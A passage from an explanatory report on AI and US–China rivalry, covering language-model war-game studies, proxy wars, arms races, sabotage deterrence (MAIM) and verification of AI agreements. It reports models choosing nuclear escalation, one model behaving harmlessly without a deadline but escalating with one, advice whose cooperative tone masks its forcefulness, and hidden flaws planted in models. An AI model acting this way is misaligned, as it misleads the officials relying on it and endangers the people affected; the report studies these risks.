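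Elbaum and Panter then showed how much such results depend on the settings. They reran the most peaceful of the three scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. They played only ten games per setting with one weak model, but the results suggest that careful users can avoid some of the danger. A commander who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily.

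Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a war game. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, in which a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each setup. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. They were also poor substitutes for individual people, because describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices. When the briefing included the president's orders to protect American lives, limit damage and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often than when the briefing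 omitted them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level.

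| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14% figure for GPT-5.2 is misleading. It represents two games, and in both the model had chosen a lesser action, which the game then raised to all-out war under a rule that simulates accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

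Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. Most worryingly, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Anyone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it harmless. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

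Payne's rules probably encouraged escalation, because the side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. No people played, so the results can't show whether humans would have behaved better under the same rules.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in under 2%.

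The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of nuclear use in each turn would use a weapon at least once in about 28% of such games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

That is still well below the 64% to 86% in Payne's table. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the design of the game, which had an opponent who retaliated and a prize for winning.

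Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the advice might change on a second try. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real policies.

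One study has compared the newer models with people, though not with experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and a group of graduate students the same briefings and choices in four exercises, including one on the United States, China and Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, depending on the model, and in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, with the sharpest rises among the models. But the models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, so a reader could not tell from the tone of the advice how forceful it was.

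Such experiments are a good way to find faults in a model before an army relies on it, but they are poor evidence of what a government would do. A real leader can ask for more time, call the other side or invent an option not on the list. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers. An army would also add its own data, instructions and human checks, which could make the system safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

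### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Kempkey and colleagues argue that research on AI and war pays too little attention to conflicts that don't begin between great powers. The world had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The researchers describe three ways such wars could lead to a larger one, and the war in Ukraine illustrates all three.

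The most direct is through allies and proxies, the local forces that an outside power arms or pays. Great powers support opposite sides, their own forces come into contact, and promises to allies make it hard to retreat. Kempkey and colleagues express this risk as a product of several probabilities. Suppose great powers take opposite sides in 30% of smaller wars, this leads to a dangerous confrontation in 10% of those cases, and leaders defuse 95% of the confrontations. The chance that any one war grows into a great-power war is then:

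0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk of war depends on leaders defusing confrontations. If leaders defused only 90% of them, the risk would double. AI could make confrontations harder to defuse if autonomous weapons fought faster than diplomats could talk, or if fake recordings made leaders distrust each other's messages.

From 2014 to 2022, Russia fought in eastern Ukraine largely through local proxies, which helped to keep the conflict limited. NATO countries responded to Russia's full invasion in 2022 by sending Ukraine large amounts of weapons, but they did not send their armies to fight. The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, none of which led to open war between the United States and the Soviet Union. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so the record does include a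 war between great powers if China counted as one at the time. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In 41% of them, the opponent escalated despite the promise.

A smaller war can also damage relations between great powers that are not fighting each other. It can break up alliances, spread disinformation and make forbidden practices seem normal. While Russia was occupied in Ukraine, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian-held territory in 2023, and Armenia, which had relied on Russian protection, turned towards the West. Changes like this leave governments unsure which promises their rivals will keep, and some may test those promises.

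A war can speed up military competition elsewhere by serving as a testing ground. Both sides in Ukraine have developed AI-assisted targeting and more autonomous drones during the fighting. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. Other armies have responded by spending more on drones and on defences against them.

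Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the spread of military AI, but they are unsure whether this makes a great-power war more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made massed tank attacks ruinously expensive. If AI generally favours the defender, governments have less reason to attack first. Kempkey and colleagues expect all three effects to raise the risk, possibly by only a little, and do not estimate by how much.

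### Whether arms races lead to war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race (82%), but in only 3 of the other 71 (4%).

Other researchers soon found problems with the count. Wallace had treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars appeared many times. His measure could also count a rapid build-up by one side as an arms race between two. Paul Diehl counted the cases again in 1983 and found that only 25% of disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war. In his sample, 77% of the wars had followed no such build-up.

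Kempkey and colleagues summarise later research that links arms races to a markedly higher probability of war between long-standing rivals. The United States and China fit that description. But the link does not prove that weapons cause wars, because governments also buy weapons when they expect a war for other reasons. Studies that start from a list of disputes also leave out arms races that never led to one.

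It is also unclear whether these findings apply to AI. Researchers usually identify an arms race by unusually fast growth in military spending or forces. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was growing far too slowly to qualify, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He saw an ordinary security dilemma rather than an arms race. Spending on AI has risen sharply since then, but most of it comes from private companies, so even a real race might not show up in military budgets.

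### How AI could make a crisis less dangerous

People have started wars through misjudgment, so AI could reduce the risk of war even if it sometimes fails. Better analysis might have shown a worried government that its rival's manoeuvres were only an exercise. Officials could also use a model to present the rival's side in a planning meeting, which they may hesitate to do themselves.

Payne's games offer limited support for this idea. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. But as deadlines approached in the other games, the models several times predicted restraint just before a nuclear attack. In one case, Gemini did not predict a strike even though it had noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal one. Such forecasts could become misleading in the last hours of a crisis,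 even if they are useful in its early weeks.

Technical standards could help with fake videos. A camera can attach a digital signature to a recording, which lets others check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. Signatures are more useful for confirming genuine recordings than for exposing false ones, because many harmless videos will also lack a signature.

AI could also help governments check whether others are keeping their agreements. In 2021 independent researchers found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in China by studying commercial satellite images. Software can search far more images than those researchers could and flag changes for inspectors. However, the same ability could help an attacker track mobile missiles, which countries move around so that some would survive a first strike. China might therefore feel less secure even if the United States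 only wanted to count its missiles.

Checking an agreement about the behaviour of military AI would be much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Because a model's answers can change, as Jensen and colleagues recorded, it can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Inspectors would also need proof that the army was using the model they had tested, since an army can replace a model with a software update.

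## Proposals for keeping the rivalry from becoming a war

The best-known plan for avoiding a war over superintelligence relies on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first through covert operations and then, if those failed, through open attacks. The threat is meant to deter states from trying.

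The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before anyone has attacked it. The plan is meant to turn the preventive attack, which most writers treat as the danger, into a rule that both sides understand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that the race itself makes states want to sabotage their rivals, whatever anyone recommends. In their view, the plan adds warnings, small steps before large ones and, eventually, inspections.

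Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. For this to work, a state has to detect a dangerous project, and both sides have to know roughly what would provoke an attack. The sabotage has to do enough damage to matter, and the victim has to respond with restraint.

### Detecting a bid for dominance

Frontier training happens in data centres that use a lot of power and give off heat, so satellites can find them. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to follow their work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that training will stay this easy to detect, because developers could spread it over many sites or build underground. Observers who can see a data centre still learn little about what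 the software inside can do.

Closer monitoring between rivals might not ease tensions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that mutual observation, as the deterrence plan describes it, could make the plan less stable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND expected each side to study the other almost to the point of paranoia and to misread what it saw. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

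A state also needs a red line, meaning a threshold that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. AI already does part of this work, and its share is growing gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Some arithmetic shows why the last steps matter most. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the speed-up would be 1 divided by the human share:

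- 90% automated: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times as fast
- 95% automated: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as fast
- 99% automated: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 times as fast

A chip shortage would keep the real figures lower. But most of the acceleration comes near the end, where a foreign spy could hardly tell 95% from 99%.

David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He argues that a state that waits for full automation is reacting as late as it can, and that the process might then move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, the process would take months or years. Parrack's estimate that extra computing power speeds up research only modestly gives them some support, though it is about a laboratory's compute,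 not a fully automated laboratory.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. In their view, governments can stay vague at first, explain themselves in talks, and use small acts of sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far. Abecassis considers this circular, because the plan uses the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor either more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

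### What sabotage could achieve

Abecassis doubts that an attacker could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. By the formula used earlier for bombed data centres, which assumes that training becomes 12 times as effective each year, losing 11% of its compute would cost a developer:

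log (1 ÷ 0.89) ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.047 years, or 17 days

A six-month delay would require destroying about 71% of it. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of necessary targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the hardware is more fragile than this, partly because a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. That is true, but the obvious place to block the supply for American AI is Taiwan, and if Beijing carried out its threat there, it would start the war that the plan is supposed to prevent.

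Sabotage can also work by creating doubt. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review Oscar Delaney wrote in a personal capacity, points out that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then be afraid to use a model that worked perfectly. This would cost far less than bombing, although an unproven claim would become less believable if nothing went wrong.

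Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic problem. A state that gives up its project loses the project, which is also roughly what it loses if a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage leaves a 10% chance of success. Trying is still worthwhile:

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

To change that result, the rival would have to threaten further damage worth more than 5 on average, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the project likely to fail. Abecassis notes that punishment is generally more likely than denial to cause escalation.

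Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it refused all inspection, its rivals would at least learn something about its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but slowing a race and gathering information is much less than the stable peace the name suggests.

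In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret. Both programmes slowed down but continued.

### How the victim would respond

Wildeford and Delaney think retaliation is the biggest problem for the threat's credibility. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that possibility before attacking an American data centre, and might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

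Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But if the threat protects power stations, it may protect data centres too, which weakens their case that a rival would dare to sabotage American AI.

A country could keep an attack from escalating by making its own AI projects easier to sabotage. Delaney suggests that supporters of the plan might put data centres in remote places, away from military bases and hospitals, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They might also forgo the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and use hacking instead of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately accepted a similar vulnerability in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles.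 However, weak security at an AI company would also let any capable thief steal a copy of its model.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this better describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that disrupting such a pursuit is self-defence. They expect governments to accept this argument once those governments understand superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, training a model is ordinary business, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. An attacker would have to justify the strike to allies and trading partners, who might see it only as the destruction of a computer building.

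Delaney also puts rough odds on the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a further 60% chance that the United States will then back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. These figures are one researcher's judgements about unprecedented events. Still, a plan with a one-in-six chance of direct confrontation between nuclear powers looks attractive only if the alternatives are much worse.

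### Resilience and reassurance

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. It would also disperse and harden its data centres so that no single attack could destroy them all. He argues that nuclear peace held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other, and that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike part of the system.

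He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much better at some things than others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would still have to build its inventions. In his view, no single moment would give either country the chance to dominate the other. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists with AI-designed pathogens.

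Hendrycks and Khoja reject this view. They think that once AI research runs by itself, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. If they are right, the promises Mazarr proposes would be worth little, because the winner could break them safely. Mazarr accepts that promises alone could not overcome the lack of trust, so most of his plan consists of preparations a country can make without trusting anyone.

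Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy has a similar purpose. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster, however AGI developed, and on keeping as many options open as possible, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The two RAND researchers want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. A country prepared in this way could wait for better evidence before using force.

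Resilience might help even a country that loses the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should compete for AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose the leading country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. After *t* years the leader has a total of 60*t* and the follower 80(*t* − 2). The follower catches up after eight years and stays ahead from then on. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second. The example assumes that the leader cannot use its two-year head start to stop the follower.

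MAIM requires AI projects, including their data centres, to stay visible and vulnerable, whereas resilience calls for hiding, dispersing and protecting them. If the United States moved its best chips underground, Beijing might conclude that Washington was preparing a secret bid for dominance. Protective measures against accidents and terrorism, such as better hospitals, repaired software and spare power equipment, do not create this suspicion. They would also be useful under any of these strategies, so governments have little reason to delay them until the debate is settled.

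### The case for a decisive American lead

Wildeford and Delaney also describe a policy of refusing to give in to sabotage. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and keep their progress secret. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The policy would keep a decisive American victory possible, and they think the United States might use such a victory to make the world more liberal and democratic.

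The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, argues that slowing AI development everywhere would give China, which is behind, time to catch up. It also objects to treating AI like missiles, which inspectors can count and governments can cap. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, the institute expects a contest over industrial inputs such as chips.

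Who benefits from a slowdown depends on its terms. A limit on the size of training runs would set the leader back more, as the think tank fears. But a freeze on each country's total number of chips would preserve an American advantage of around nine to one, so Beijing would object.

China would have good reason to fear a decisive American lead, as Katzke and Futerman argued about a crash project. Delaney considers ways to reduce that fear, such as Washington giving its most capable AI a rule never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. Even if American leaders agreed to this, Chinese officials would need to inspect the system to believe the rule was in place, and they would need to believe that nobody could change it later.

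### A game of mutual sabotage

Root's analysis of the race between the United States and China starts with a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the trade game described earlier. In Root's game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply the same kind of game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

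The following numbers are invented, but they produce the same result. Each government chooses once, without knowing what the other will do, and the payoffs stand for growth.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4 each | United States 1, China 5 |
| United States sabotages | United States 5, China 1 | 2 each |

Sabotage is worth one point more than cooperation whatever the other side does, so each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

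Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might provide. If a country that sabotages alone gains another 3 points because it reaches the weapons first, and its victim loses another 3, the saboteur gets 8 and the victim −2. Sabotage then beats cooperation by 4 points instead of 1, whatever the other side does.

The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse in Root's models. So does repeating the game, although repetition made restraint possible in the trade game. One likely reason is that a country can always answer a tariff with its own the next year, but might be unable to respond after a rival's breakthrough.

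Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Return to the first table and suppose that each country's sabotage adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps because a sabotaged developer skips safety tests to recover lost time. If the catastrophe would cost each country 20, every act of sabotage costs both of them:

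0.1 × 20 = 2

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4 each | United States −1, China 3 |
| United States sabotages | United States 3, China −1 | −2 each |

Cooperation is now better for the United States in both columns (4 rather than 3, and −1 rather than −2), and the same is true for China, even though neither side has become kinder or more trusting.

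The change depends on the numbers. With wonder weapons, sabotage gains a country 4 and adds only 2 to its expected losses, so both sides return to sabotage unless the loss from a catastrophe would exceed 40. It also depends on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders thought that sabotage added only three percentage points of risk, they would expect to lose 0.6 and gain 1, and they would go ahead even if Washington cooperated. Fear of AI can discourage sabotage only if leaders believe that their own conduct makes the catastrophe more likely, because a danger that exists whatever a government does cannot affect its choice. Joint research on AI accidents could therefore do more for cooperation than another declaration of goodwill.

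### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting, not in a treaty. The commitment does not stop either side from using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, and it includes no inspections. Neither side gave up much by making it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It is mainly useful as a starting point for more detailed talks.

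The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 are vaguer. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable for it. Neither account contains a specific limit on AI that one government could later accuse the other of breaking.

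Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, in the first three-way summit between their countries' leaders. They issued a "Declaration Toward Peace", which analysts called vague. Nuclear arms were on the agenda, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), and the meeting at least brought together the three countries with the largest arsenals. An agreement on AI in nuclear command would be much more useful if it included Russia.

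On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and each might find a British text easier to sign than one drafted by the other. But a text that every member can accept will probably leave the hardest questions to later talks. Disclosure of incidents looks like the most promising part, because it would give rivals facts about a danger they share.

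### What inspectors could check

Agreements on AI will need ways to check compliance, because each side could gain a great deal by cheating. Delaney thinks the stability of any slowdown depends crucially on these checks. Physical things are the easiest to check.

| What to verify | How | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Records and inspectors at the few advanced factories | A secret factory, or false descriptions of chips |
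| Existing chips | A register, location signals and random visits | Chips that were never on the register |
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, power use and visits | Many small sites, or sites underground |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips and the data centre | Splitting a run or disguising it as other work |
| What a model can do | Tests by outside experts | Hiding the best model, or improving it after the test |
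| Research methods | Interviews and spying | Silence |

A register of chips could be quite effective. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. At 40% of peak speed, finishing such a run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 3% of them, enough for that run, inspectors who asked to see 100 chips at random would very probably find at least one missing:

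1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and that the country can't put another chip in the missing one's place.

The same run would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 30,000 American homes, and that much power use is hard to hide in one place. If the country divided the chips among 100 sites, each site would have about 290 chips and use 0.4 megawatts, and a satellite picture would show nothing unusual. Sending results between so many sites would slow the training, though better methods could reduce the delay.

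Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among the measures that states could use, but neither reveals everything that matters. A data centre can use the same chips to serve customers and to automate AI research, so a ban on "intelligence recursion" would require inspectors to examine the work itself. Companies would then fear for their trade secrets, and governments for their military secrets. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that further training and better tools can make a finished model considerably more capable. A test result can therefore go out of date even if everyone follows the rules.

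An agreement to limit the number of chips or the size of training runs is much more practical than one to limit how intelligent AI may become. But negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, because a training run of any given size produces a better model as methods improve.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

Export controls help in some ways. They have made governments and companies learn who owns advanced chips and where they are, which an agreement would also require. Few factories can make these chips, so a few allied governments could keep count of the new chips produced. Washington could also offer to ease the controls in negotiations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang included limits on the spread of chips in their strategy alongside MAIM.

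Current export controls make it harder to count AI chips reliably. Smuggled chips go to buyers with strong reasons to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, and the difference is enough for more than 40 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip factories, which foreign inspectors have no access to.

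A wider gap in computing power may also increase Beijing's fears. Delaney suggests that China might refrain from sabotage if it expects to catch up quickly, for example by stealing American models, but that a shortage of chips could keep it from competing even if it had the same models. If so, successful chip controls would remove one reason for China to hold back. They would also make Washington less interested in a deal, since the side with most of the chips has the most to lose from a limit.

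Timing has made this worse, because the American rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that Beijing is in no hurry to meet American demands. A Chinese official who wanted to propose limits on AI would have found it hard that week to argue that Washington was seeking stability rather than advantage.

The United States could license more Nvidia H200 chips for Chinese data centres that accepted location tracking and inspections, and refuse them to others. China would get more computing power, and the United States would learn where some of it was. But Chinese regulators have already summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking in its chips, and they would be unlikely to accept such monitoring unless American data centres accepted it too. The United States would then have to let Chinese inspectors count the chips of Microsoft, Google and the AI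 laboratories, which no American administration has offered to do.
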